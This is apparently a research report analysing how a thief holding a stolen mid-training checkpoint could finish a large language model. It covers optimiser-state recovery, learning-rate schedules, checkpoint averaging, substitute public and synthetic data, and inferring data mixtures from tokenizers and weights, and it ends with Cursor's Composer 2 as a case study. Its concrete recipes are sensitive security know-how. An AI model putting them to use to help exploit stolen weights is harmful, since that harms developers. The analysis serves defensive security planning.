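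Later updates are usually smaller because gradients from different batches partly cancel out in m, the running average of gradients. If the gradients were pure noise, m would typically be about √(0.1/1.9), or 0.23, times the size of a single gradient. The first step after a restart would then be more than four times as large as a normal one, and it would depend on a single batch. Across hundreds of billions of weights, such a step can noticeably damage the model.

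If the software empties the averages but keeps the old step counter, the corrections have almost no effect, and the first update is 0.1/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate, where β₂ is the factor for v. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) works this out for weights that a training method adds late in a run. With β₂ at 0.999, a common default, the first update is 3.16 times the learning rate, which may explain the brief jumps in loss that follow. With K2-Horizon's β₂ of 0.95, it would be 0.45 times the learning rate.

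The standard remedy is to start with a very low learning rate and raise it gradually, so that the averages have time to become reliable. After discarding the optimiser state, the K2 Team warmed up for 1,000 steps, which used 33.6 billion tokens. Only part of that training was wasted, because the model kept learning at a lower rate. The team also planned a warm-up of 150 to 1,250 steps at the start of each mid-training stage, so a thief who began at one of these boundaries would need no more warm-up than the developer did.

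A thief could also estimate some of the missing state. Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps a running average of the gradients but not of their squares. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes a procedure for switching from Muon to AdamW that runs several batches through the model without changing it and uses the squared gradients to fill in v. A few extra batches add almost no compute to a run of several hundred thousand steps.

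In most experiments, losing the optimiser state has no lasting effect. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) continued training a model with 405 million weights, once with its old optimiser state and once without. The losses differed slightly at first, but after 40 billion tokens any difference was within random variation. This is consistent with how quickly Adam's averages decay, since they retain less than 1% of the old state after 100 steps.

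*Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) deliberately reset the optimizer state. With a variant of Adam and full-precision storage, the final loss was 3.24 with or without resets. With 8-bit storage, resets and a better rounding method together lowered the loss from 3.40 to 3.24. Skipping the learning-rate warm-up also seems to do little lasting harm. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), starting at the full learning rate caused a large initial spike in the loss but had no later consequences.

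Keeping a large run stable may be harder than restarting it. *K2-Horizon* reports that the team rolled the 375B model back to an older checkpoint 40 times during pretraining. In one stretch, the software restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before the engineers went further back. A checkpoint contains little of the judgement behind these decisions. However, the team rolled back only three times during mid-training, when the learning rate was mostly lower. A thief who moved straight to that stage might avoid the hardest part of the run.

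### Schedules with and without a fixed end

Until about 2024, most developers of large language models lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. If one ignores the warm-up and lets the rate fall to zero, the rate at step t is:

η(t) = ½ · η_max · (1 + cos(πt/T))

The peak learning rate is η_max, and T is the planned number of steps. Because the formula includes T, the current learning rate η shows how far the run has progressed: t/T = arccos(2η/η_max − 1)/π. If a checkpoint from step 100,000 has a learning rate at 85% of its peak, the run is about a quarter complete, and the developer planned roughly 395,000 steps.

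A cosine learning-rate schedule makes it awkward to stop early or continue past the planned end. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* that a run of any length did best when the cosine curve matched that length. A model halfway along a longer curve did worse than one whose schedule ended at that point. After the end of the curve, the learning rate was too low for much further progress, and raising it again caused a spike in loss that the model was slow to recover from.

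That last finding seems to conflict with *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, where the spike had no later consequences. The length of the further training may explain the difference. The 2023 experiments were planned for almost 300 billion tokens of new text, which gave the model plenty of time to recover. A thief who could continue training only briefly would have more reason to worry about the spike.

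A warmup-stable-decay schedule instead keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. Hu and colleagues used it for MiniCPM, a family of small models from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. In tests on a model with 36 million weights, they took checkpoints from three points in the constant phase and finished each with decays of different lengths. A decay over 10% of the total tokens was enough for the best result, while 2.5% was too short. The loss matched or fell below that of a full cosine run.

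Hägele and colleagues found much the same with larger models. A model with 1 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 46.26 on standard tests when trained with a cosine schedule and 46.23 when trained with a constant learning rate followed by a decay over the last 20% of steps. A much smaller model trained on 20 billion tokens nearly matched cosine with a decay over only 5% of the steps. The researchers suggest that the decay can take up less than 20% of a long run, as long as it still has enough steps.

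This kind of schedule has since become common. Tian and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 among the models that used it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls it the emerging standard for pretraining. Developers like it because they can extend a run, or test a finished version of the model, without starting again. It also helps a thief, who can finish the model from any checkpoint in the constant phase without knowing how long the developer meant to continue.

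Finishing a run can be cheap for a small model. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model trained on 43.5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and another 6.5 billion as the rate decayed. Pretraining cost about $4,765 in total, so the decay cost around $620 if cost was proportional to the number of tokens. The developers also changed the data and doubled the length of the texts at the start of the decay, so the fall in loss that followed was not due to the learning rate alone.

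A developer who returned to cosine schedules would gain little security, because a thief could abandon the original curve and lower the learning rate sooner. The developer would also find it less convenient to change the planned end of a run. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging weights along a cosine run gave results close to those of shorter runs with their own complete schedules.

### Averaging in place of decay

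With several checkpoints, a thief can get much of the benefit of decay without any further training. Suppose the learning rate is constant, and a thief has the weights θ₀ and three later checkpoints. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the total updates between one checkpoint and the next, so that θ₁ = θ₀ − g₁, θ₂ = θ₁ − g₂ and θ₃ = θ₂ − g₃. The average of the four is:

(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) / 4 = θ₀ − ¾g₁ − ½g₂ − ¼g₃

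The later an update, the less it counts, as if the learning rate had fallen in a straight line. Tian and colleagues proved more generally that different weightings of the checkpoints imitate different decay curves. The match is only approximate, because the smaller steps of a real decay would have taken the model to slightly different weights, where the gradients would also have been different.

Averaging works well in practice. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested it at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. For a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion weights, averaging checkpoints from the constant phase raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 54.3 to 61.6. They also split a smaller model's run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained each branch on another 250 billion, one with a constant learning rate and the other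 with a decaying one. The averaged checkpoints from the constant branch did much better than the decaying branch at first, and about equally well by the end.

Hägele and colleagues had found a year earlier that averaging gave a higher loss than a proper decay. Tian and colleagues' results suggest why the studies disagree. Their averaged model also had a slightly higher loss than the decayed one (0.697 against 0.675), but it did better on most tests. A model with lower loss is usually more useful, but small differences in loss are evidently not a reliable way to choose between these two methods.

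The number of checkpoints matters less than one might expect. Tian and colleagues averaged different numbers of them from the same stretch of 80 billion tokens:

| Checkpoints in the average | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.33 |
| 2 | 62.77 |
| 4 | 63.36 |
| 8 | 63.78 |
| 16 | 63.63 |

Most of the improvement came with the second checkpoint. This probably overstates its value, because the language modelling score rose by almost 15 points while scores in the other four categories rose by between 0.6 and 1.9. Li and colleagues also found that averaging more checkpoints helped modestly, with an average of 15 checkpoints scoring nearly one point higher than an average of three.

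The spacing of the checkpoints matters too. In the same experiments, the best interval was around 8 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion weights and around 80 billion tokens for one with 100 billion weights. Early in training, when the weights were still changing quickly, averages of widely spaced checkpoints were worse than the latest checkpoint alone. Averaging needs little tuning, since *Extra-Merge* (2026) found that a plain average gave a lower and steadier loss than averages that favored recent checkpoints.

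Developers now rely on averaging in their most expensive runs. During the 25-trillion-token run described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's researchers averaged checkpoints to estimate how good the model would be after learning-rate decay. The averages' advantage over single checkpoints narrowed once the real decay began, but the final base model was still an average. For the 375B model, the K2 Team averaged four checkpoints spaced 1,500 steps, or about 50 billion tokens, apart. The team then raised the learning rate back to its peak for mid-training, so that model also went through a real decay.

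### One checkpoint or several

A thief with enough computing power could finish a competent model from a single checkpoint in the constant phase. If the decay takes 10% of all training tokens, as Hu and colleagues estimate, someone who stole the 375B model after 7.05 trillion tokens would need about 0.78 trillion more, or about 5% of the tokens in the full pretraining run. The thief could combine the decay with mid-training, as the K2 Team did, and so would not need a separate run for it. The result would lack whatever the model would have learned from the remaining pretraining, and its quality would depend heavily on the data the thief could find.

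With a few more checkpoints, the thief could average them, skip the learning-rate decay and use the model at once. The extra checkpoints help less if the thief intends to train the model further. When Li and colleagues continued pretraining from an average of checkpoints and from a single checkpoint, the average gave a slightly lower loss at first, but the two models ended with about the same overall performance.

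Extra checkpoints can also help a thief recover from a failed run. When a small model's training collapsed because the learning rate was too high, Li and colleagues averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse and restarted from there, and the run got past the point where it had failed. A thief might also be able to combine incomplete copies. Sun and colleagues took the odd-numbered layers of a model from one checkpoint and the even-numbered layers from the next, together with the matching optimiser state. After further training, the loss was the same as in the uninterrupted run. Their checkpoints were only 50 or 100 steps apart and came from fine-tuning or short continued pretraining, when weights change slowly, so the method may not work as well with checkpoints from early pretraining.

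Protecting all but one checkpoint would therefore achieve little against a well-funded thief. Keeping configuration files, logs and experimental results separate from the weights would at least force the thief to redo some of the developer's work. But the published recipes are now good enough that the thief would more often finish late, with a somewhat worse model, than fail.

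## Finishing a stolen run without the developer's data

To continue a run, a thief needs training data as well as a checkpoint. A resumable checkpoint records how far the run had got in the developer's data, but the data itself is stored separately and is bulky. The part of K2-Horizon's training data that the institute published takes up 21.6 TB, about 28 times as much as the finished 375B model. A thief with only a checkpoint will probably have to train it on other data. The outcome then depends on how much the model loses in the switch and how good the new data is.

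### Forgetting and replay

A model stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training on new text can damage what it learned from the old. Let g_old and g_new be the gradients of the loss on old and new text. With plain gradient descent, a small step on new text with learning rate η changes the loss on old text by about:

−η (g_old · g_new)

If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the old loss falls too. This should happen for much of what a model learns from English text, since grammar and common facts carry over from one collection to another. If the gradients conflict, the old loss rises, which researchers call forgetting. Training doesn't correct this because it uses only the loss on the new text.

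The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old text into the new. If a share r of each batch is old text, the change in the old loss becomes about:

−η [(1 − r)(g_old · g_new) + r |g_old|²]

The added term always lowers the old loss. It also tends to grow as the model forgets, because the gradient on the old text gets steeper as the weights move away from values that suited that text. A small share of old text can therefore be enough to keep the forgetting from getting much worse. Adam's updates are more complicated, but roughly the same reasoning applies.

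Performance can also drop after a change of data and then recover. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continued training, calls this the stability gap and notes that theory does not yet explain it well. Part of the drop comes from raising the learning rate again. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate while continuing on the same data, and the loss rose by up to 0.1. When they also switched to a different dataset, the loss on the old data rose by up to 0.35, so the new text seems to account for most of the increase.

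Such drops also occur in large runs. During the last stage of mid-training, the 375B K2-Horizon model's scores on a reasoning test and a programming test fell sharply and recovered by the next checkpoint. A thief who tested a new dataset only briefly could easily reject a good one, or stop training during a temporary drop.

### Experiments with a change of data

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a developer who obtains new data has to train a new model from scratch. They pretrained models with 405 million and 10 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. They then continued training on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, another public English collection, or on 200 billion tokens of German web text, each time raising the learning rate to its original peak and lowering it again. For comparison, they trained models from scratch on the old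 and new data together.

The table shows the smaller model's final losses. Its loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the change. Replayed text took the place of new text, so within each column, every row except the last had the same amount of training.

| Share of old text | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
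| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Trained from scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Replaying 1% of old text prevented two-thirds of the forgetting in the English case and did not measurably worsen performance on the new text. The German case needed far more replay, as expected from the gradients. A thief who continues an English-language run on other English text is much closer to the English case.

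The model with 10 billion weights behaved similarly. Its loss on the Pile was 1.75 before the change, 1.98 after continuing without replay, and 1.79 with 5% replay. A model trained only on SlimPajama had a loss of 2.08 on the Pile. Without replay, the model therefore lost about 70% of the advantage its earlier training gave it on the Pile, compared with only about 12% with replay.

This made little difference on standard tests. Averaged over 13 of them, the model scored 47.5 without replay and 47.7 with it, while full retraining on both datasets gave 48.0. The original model had scored 43.5, so even training without replay clearly improved it. Loss on the developer's old text is evidently a stricter measure than these tests, and it matters to a thief only as far as it affects what the model can do.

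The averages hide one large difference on MMLU, where the fully retrained model scored 37.8 and the one with replay scored 28.8, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. The researchers suspect this was due to the limited amount of training. They cite a later project in which a different team used the same techniques with 60% replay and saw its MMLU score improve.

In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia used further pretraining to try to improve a more heavily trained model, which had 15 billion weights and had already seen 8 trillion tokens. Its average on four tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics in three languages and programming was 48.9. With the best recipe they found, it rose to 55.0 after 100 billion more tokens, 56.1 after 300 billion and 56.8 after a trillion. Adding 100 billion tokens, just over 1% more training, thus achieved about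 three-quarters of the gain from adding a trillion.

The team also varied the proportions of the data. After 300 billion tokens of the original mix, the average was 51.5. Keeping only the better web pages gave 52.5, and leaving out the English web crawl gave 52.9. Every alternative they tried did at least slightly better than the original mix, so a late change in proportions does not necessarily do harm. However, nearly all of the text came from the original dataset, so the experiment is better evidence of how well a developer can continue training its own model than of what a stranger could do.

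Both studies are old and used small models. Evidence from larger runs comes mostly from developers who changed their own data for practical reasons, without a comparison run. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how DeepSeek took a DeepSeek-V2 checkpoint from before the learning-rate decay and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens, with 30% replay. The model became much better at programming and kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

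A more recent example is K2-Horizon's 375B model, whose data mix the K2 Team changed almost halfway through pretraining. They increased the share of web text and replaced some source code with worked reasoning about code. *K2-Horizon* reports that the loss on the new mix fell from 1.10 at the start to 1.01 after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 0.98 at the end. The run evidently survived the change, and the finished model was competitive with others of its size. But the two mixes probably shared many sources, which would have acted as a large amount of replay.

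These developers could all replay the real old data, whereas a thief would have to replay something that merely resembles it. Cursor's continued training of Kimi K2.5 is closer to a thief's situation, since another company had chosen the original text. If the main purpose of replay is to keep the gradients on general text from being ignored, a good public collection of text should provide much of the same benefit, but none of the experiments measured how much.

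### What a thief could use instead

Much of any developer's pretraining data is likely to come from the public web, and several organisations have published large, cleaned collections of web data. K2-Horizon is a good test of how well these collections could replace a developer's own data, because the K2 Team documented nearly everything it used.

| Data for K2-Horizon | Amount | How others can get it |
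|---|---|---|
| Web text, some of it with added questions and answers | 5.29 TB | Download from the institute |
| Mathematics with worked reasoning | 4.46 TB | Download from the institute |
| Programming tasks and solutions | 3.28 TB | Download from the institute |
| Planning, weighing alternatives and other kinds of reasoning | 8.37 TB | Download from the institute |
| Instructions and conversations | 0.16 TB | Download from the institute |
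| Public collections of web text, code, mathematics and instructions | About 9.4 trillion tokens | Mostly from the original publishers |
| Text in languages other than English | About 1.9 trillion tokens | Mostly from public sources |
| Data for mid-training and post-training | 1.17 trillion tokens | Generate again with published software |

A thief would have more than enough text here to finish most runs, and it is good enough to train a strong model. At the end of mid-training, the 375B K2-Horizon model scored 89.5 on MMLU and 92.5 on the AIME mathematics competition. Qwen3.5, a similarly large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 92.8 and 90.0. Qwen3.5 had already been through post-training, which if anything puts K2-Horizon at a slight disadvantage in this comparison.

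Most of the team's synthetic text came from models that anyone can download. To make a programming task, for example, the software combined one of 1,304 known algorithms with a piece of real code and random choices of difficulty, style and subject. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B then wrote the task and a solution. The team produced 259 million tasks this way. The team did not check most of the answers, reasoning that a solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps.

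That approach worked despite obvious flaws in the data. More than 80% of the mathematics problems came from templates, and 4% just asked about prime numbers or factors, yet the model did well on mathematics tests. This suggests that synthetic text does not have to be very refined to be useful at this scale. A later thief would probably also have better models for generating data. The K2 Team switched to newer models, including Kimi K3, in post-training and found that they improved the results.

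Getting the mix wrong would also probably do little harm. The K2 Team compared three mixes, which ranged from 23.0% to 36.8% web text and from 4.1% to 13.1% instruction data. For a model with about 31 billion weights, the team predicted average scores of 57.4, 56.7 and 55.1, a difference of 2.3 points between the best and worst mixes. They concluded that new and varied data had helped more than careful mixing. The predictions are extrapolated from models at most a twentieth as large, and all three mixes were sensible, but the results suggest that the contents of a private dataset are worth more than its proportions.

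### Why the last data is the hardest to replace

Leading developers say little about their data, so any comparison with the public collections is partly guesswork. They can buy archives that are not on the open web, pay experts to write difficult problems, and learn from conversations with their users. They can also generate synthetic data with models they have never released and build realistic settings for agents to practise in, such as copies of company software. A thief may be less concerned about copyright than a lawful developer and could use some material that public collections leave out, but that does not help with data that only one company has.

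Most of this special material probably matters more late in training than early on. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens of general web text, and one large sample of it can replace another. Late-stage datasets are much smaller and teach the skills customers pay for. For example, Olmo 2 7B's score jumped during mid-training.

Timing accounts for part of the effect, as Parmar and colleagues showed. They had a new set of questions and answers, only 2.8 billion tokens in all, and added it to 300 billion tokens of further training in different ways:

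| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original mix throughout | 51.5 |
| Questions and answers included throughout | 53.4 |
| Original mix for 250 billion tokens, then questions and answers included for 50 billion | 54.3 |

The model did best when it saw the new material only in the last sixth of training. In later tests with better mixes, switching worked best once the learning rate had fallen to a fifth of its starting value. Switching at that point gave 56.1, compared with 52.8 for switching at the beginning. The team's explanation is that the learning rate must be high enough for the model to learn from the new data but low enough to avoid instability. The model is also less likely to forget what it sees last, because no other text follows it.

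At about four bytes per token, 2.8 billion tokens is around 11 GB. The most valuable part of a developer's data may therefore be much smaller than the model, and a thief who found it on the same system could take both. Storing late-stage data separately from the checkpoints is an easy precaution that makes this harder.

Public models can supply some substitutes for the developer's data. The K2 Team had strong models carry out tasks and used the records as training data. A model's ability limits this method, but the team found ways to partly overcome this limit. In one, a second model could see the correct solution and gave the first model hints without revealing the answer. Retrying the failed tasks this way raised the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt from 54% to 73%. This only works for tasks whose solutions someone already has.

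K2-Horizon's remaining weaknesses may indicate what public data lacks. After post-training, the 375B model came first or second among five open-weight models on most agent and programming tests, but it trailed furthest in expert-level science. Hard scientific problems with reliable solutions may be difficult to obtain from the web or from another model. The K2 Team does not attribute the deficit to the data, however, and the model was smaller than most of its rivals, which could also explain the gap.

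### Inferring the mix from the tokenizer

A thief who wanted to imitate the missing data could look for traces of it in the stolen files. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the tokenizer contains some surprisingly precise traces.

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. The software starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges it into one new unit, and repeats this many thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order. Since each merged pair was the most frequent one at that moment, the list gives some information about how common different pairs were in the sample.

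Suppose that a sample consists of English and program code, and that equal amounts of the two contain these pairs:

| Pair | In English | In code |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolon, line break | 0 | 60 |
| t, h | 80 | 20 |
| Closing bracket, line break | 0 | 40 |

If a is the share of code, the three pairs occur in proportion to 60a, 80 − 60a and 40a. If the tokenizer merged them in the order of the table, 60a must be at least 80 − 60a, so a is at least two-thirds. Also, 80 − 60a must be at least 40a, so a is at most 80%. This calculation ignores the small effect of each merge on later counts. Each further merge adds similar conditions. Hayase and colleagues' software searches for the proportions that best fit all the conditions, and allows small violations because its example texts are not the ones the developer used.

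The method was very accurate on tokenizers the researchers built themselves. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was less than a tenth of a percentage point. Five types of mostly English text, such as books and academic papers, were harder to tell apart because they use much the same words, and the error rose to about 1.3 points. When the researchers estimated the frequencies of ten languages from Wikipedia for a tokenizer built on web pages, the error was about 1.7 points.

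They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. They estimated that the text used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer was 39% non-English, and that the text used for the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and the first two generations of Claude was about 63% and 57.5% code, respectively. The models themselves may have learned from a very different mix.

Estimates from Llama's tokenizer can be checked because Meta reported the model's training data. Meta said 4.5% came from books and about 82% from two collections of web pages, but the tokenizer estimates were 23% and 11%. Hayase and colleagues conclude that Meta probably built the tokenizer from different text. K2-Horizon's tokenizer sample also differed from its pretraining mix. Arabic made up about 24% of the sample because the team wanted the tokenizer to handle Arabic well. All languages other than English together made up roughly 7% of the pretraining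 mix, so someone who relied on the tokenizer would have used several times too much Arabic.

The method doesn't work for late-stage data. Developers build the tokenizer before the run, so it can't show what they added to the mix later, in what order, or how they selected the best pages. If the pretraining proportions are worth only a couple of points, even a perfect estimate of them would not bring a thief much closer to the original model.

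A stolen base model might provide a better estimate of the training data mix. It is trained to match the frequencies of its training text, so if it generates many documents without a prompt, the proportions of web pages, code and mathematics among them should roughly reflect the mix. The estimate would favour text from more recent training and would miss any data the developer was saving for later.

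### Inferring the text from the weights

The weights also hold information about individual texts. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to use it to find substitutes for unknown fine-tuning data. They assumed that an attacker has the model's weights before fine-tuning, θ₀, and afterwards, θ₁. The difference between them shows the direction in which the missing data moved the model. For any candidate text x, the attacker can calculate the small update u(x) that training on it would cause, and then look for a set S of texts with the highest total:

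Σ u(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀), summed over all x in S

A high total means that the updates from these texts together move the model in the right direction. The researchers chose the texts one at a time, taking account of those they had already selected. Taking the texts with the highest individual scores worked badly because they tended to resemble one another. To save computing power, the researchers used only the gradients of the model's last layer and compressed these to a few thousand numbers per text.

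One test used GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 news items to sort them into four categories. The method picked 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the fine-tuned model labelled them. A new model trained on these passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for a random selection and 88% for the original data. With 14 categories, the substitute fell much further short of the original data, reaching 60%, compared with 40% for a random selection and 88% for the original data.

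The researchers also tested ordinary text prediction, using a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Perplexity was 2.30 after training on the selected texts, 3.31 after training on random ones and 2.01 after training on the real data. A much simpler method, choosing the texts the model already predicted best, gave 2.76. By the researchers' measures of similarity, the selected texts were hardly closer to the real data than random ones, so the selection method found texts with a similar effect on the model but did not recover the developer's data.

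For a thief this distinction might not matter, since an equally useful dataset is all that is needed. The larger problem is that a frontier run differs from these experiments in almost every respect:

| | In the experiments | In a frontier pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Known weights of a capable model | Random weights that the thief may not have |
| Text behind the change | 10,000 examples of up to 64 tokens | Trillions of tokens |
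| Content | One kind of task or text | Nearly everything on the web, and more |
| Length of training | Three passes over a small dataset | Hundreds of thousands of steps |
| Largest model | 3 billion weights | Hundreds of billions of weights |

The length of training matters because the method scores each text mainly by its effect near a straight line from the first weights to the last. Over a whole pretraining run, the weights take a long, winding path, and a text that was useful at the start may do nothing later. With two neighbouring checkpoints, the starting weights would be known, but in K2-Horizon's run even those were 8.4 billion tokens apart, and the difference between them combines the effects of all that text. The optimiser state covers a shorter period, but its average of recent gradients still reflects several hundred million tokens.

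The search would also take a lot of computing power. K2-Horizon's web collection alone has 7.75 billion documents, with about 6.75 trillion tokens. To calculate even the last layer's gradient for each document, the thief would have to run the model on it, which takes roughly a third of the computing power of training on that document. A thief could search only a sample, but might do better to use the computing power for more training.

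The method is more promising for a short, specialised stage, such as supervised fine-tuning, if the thief has checkpoints from both before and after it. But then the thief already has the model trained on the missing data, so substitute data would mainly be useful for teaching the same skills to a different model.

Some models can also repeat passages of their training data word for word. Hayase and colleagues mention evidence that GPT-3.5 memorised many copyrighted books. A thief could not recover the whole dataset this way, because the weights are too small to hold it. At 2 bytes per weight, the 375B model contains about 6.1 trillion bits, or 0.4 bits for each of its 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens. Its loss partway through pretraining was 0.88, which means that text compressed by a model this good would need roughly 1.3 bits per token. A file the size of the weights could therefore hold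 less than a third of the dataset, even if it contained only compressed text.

Small datasets are different, as Morris and colleagues point out, because a model can easily memorise thousands of fine-tuning examples. An attacker could therefore recover some late-stage data from the model itself, especially if the developer trained on it several times. An attacker could also test whether the developer trained on a known document. But Hayase and colleagues cite a survey in which many such tests did little better than chance when the developer had removed duplicates from the pretraining data, as developers usually do.

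New text the model generates may be more useful to a thief than text it has memorized. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that someone who continues training an open-weight model without its data could use the model to generate the replay text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) is one of several recent works on the idea. Such text would come from roughly the same distribution as the original data, including parts missing from public collections. It would also repeat the model's mistakes and could only preserve what the model has already learned. For a mid-training stage of 1.9 trillion tokens with 5% replay, the thief would need about 95 billion tokens of it, which is a lot but far less than the synthetic text that went into K2-Horizon.

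### Exact, equal or merely useful

A thief cannot continue the run exactly without the developer's data, because the run would have to process the same tokens in the same order, and no known method comes close to recovering them. A thief who copied both the data and a resumable checkpoint could continue the run almost exactly, but exactness would matter little. The developer's next checkpoint is valuable for its abilities, and other weights with the same abilities would be just as useful.

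Whether a thief could make an equally good model depends on what data the developer used. If the developer relied mostly on public text and on synthetic data from open-weight models, a capable team could probably come within a few points of the finished model on most tests. The K2 Team built a competitive model from public sources and published methods, which supports this. If a leading developer used large amounts of private late-stage data, a thief who stole a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining seems unlikely to match the finished model. The thief might equal it in general knowledge and in subjects with plenty of public problems, such as school mathematics, but would probably fall short in expert science and in long tasks in unfamiliar software.

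Lacking the developer's data is only an inconvenience for a thief who wants a strong model but doesn't need the best one. Ibrahim and colleagues' larger model gained about four points on average from training on unfamiliar English text, even without replay. Parmar and colleagues got most of their improvement from 100 billion tokens. Neither experiment involved a frontier model, and the second used mostly the original data, but both results are consistent with what developers have since done at larger scale.

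A thief also has less data to replace if the checkpoint comes from later in the run. After mid-training, the weights already contain much of what the model could learn from the private late-stage data, so the thief has to replace only the post-training data. Even if the developer has kept the late-stage data secret for years, a thief who steals the first checkpoint trained on it gets a good part of its value.

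## Building a different product on someone else's checkpoint

A thief can turn a stolen checkpoint into a different product from the one its developer planned. Someone who wants a programming assistant, for example, can train the checkpoint mainly on code and skip whatever else the developer meant to teach it. The developer's private data then matters less, because the thief needs data for the new product. Companies do this lawfully with open-weight models. One of the best-documented cases is Composer 2, a programming model that Cursor released in March 2026.

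Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI agents. It offers customers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both compete with it, and The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes how this left Cursor with little control over its prices. Cursor wanted a good model of its own quickly. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano said that learning pretraining first, then mid-training, then reinforcement learning would have taken a very long time. Cursor worked in the opposite order, relying on reinforcement learning for its first Composer model and adding a large amount of further pretraining for Composer 2. A rival with a stolen checkpoint could also start with reinforcement learning and leave learning to pretrain for later.

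### Choosing a base

Cursor compared three Chinese open-weight models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives their results on three internal tests:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding knowledge (higher is better) | 83.2% | 68.9% | 79.2% |
| Errors in reconstructing an edited file (lower is better) | 86 | 66 | 92 |
| Total loss on Cursor's own code, in millions (lower is better) | 13.81 | 11.75 | 14.11 |

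The knowledge questions came from cases where an earlier Composer model had needed to search the web or read a library's source code. The second test gave the model a long series of edits and required it to write out the resulting file. The third measured how well the model predicted Cursor's private code, which could not have been in its training data.

Kimi K2.5 was best only on the first test, and DeepSeek V3.2 was clearly better on the other two. Cursor chose Kimi because it performed well overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

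The team mostly measured knowledge and prediction, which a model acquires in pretraining and mid-training. It ignored tests of how well the models worked as agents, because reinforcement learning can change those abilities so much that a base model's score is a poor guide to the final result. For a company with Cursor's plans, a checkpoint that had not yet gone through post-training might therefore have been nearly as attractive as a finished model.

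### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Kimi K2.5 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion work on any one token. Cursor continued its pretraining in three phases:

1. Most of the computing power went into a mix of mainly code, in texts of up to 32,000 tokens.
2. A shorter phase extended this to 256,000 tokens, so that the model could work with large amounts of code at once.
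3. A brief round of supervised fine-tuning used selected programming tasks.

Cursor has not given a token count, but Cassano described the amount of code as almost on the scale of pretraining. Each doubling of the training lowered the loss on Cursor's own code by about the same amount.

The team also tested whether this stage was worthwhile. They gave a smaller Qwen model with 30 billion weights three amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Checkpoints with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. Three checkpoints of one model are limited evidence, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning does not make up for a weaker base.

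The team then ran reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of Cursor's editor, with the same tools that customers' agents would have. The model attempted each task several times, and the software rewarded the better attempts. The model never trained on that task again, and harder tasks became more common as training went on. It also earned smaller rewards for good coding style and communication, and a penalty for length taught it to be quick on easy requests. When bad habits appeared, such as writing long chains of reasoning into code comments, the team sometimes added a new reward to correct them.

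The model also learned to summarise its own work when it ran out of space and then continue from the summary. Cassano said it could take in 200,000 tokens at once but worked on some tasks for millions of tokens.

### The results

The table compares Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 and other leading models of the time. CursorBench uses tasks from Cursor's engineers, SWE-bench Multilingual uses bugs in open-source software in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks. Brackets show a developer's own figure where it differs from the one Cursor used.

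| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 (73.3) | 59.6 (56.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 (77.3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

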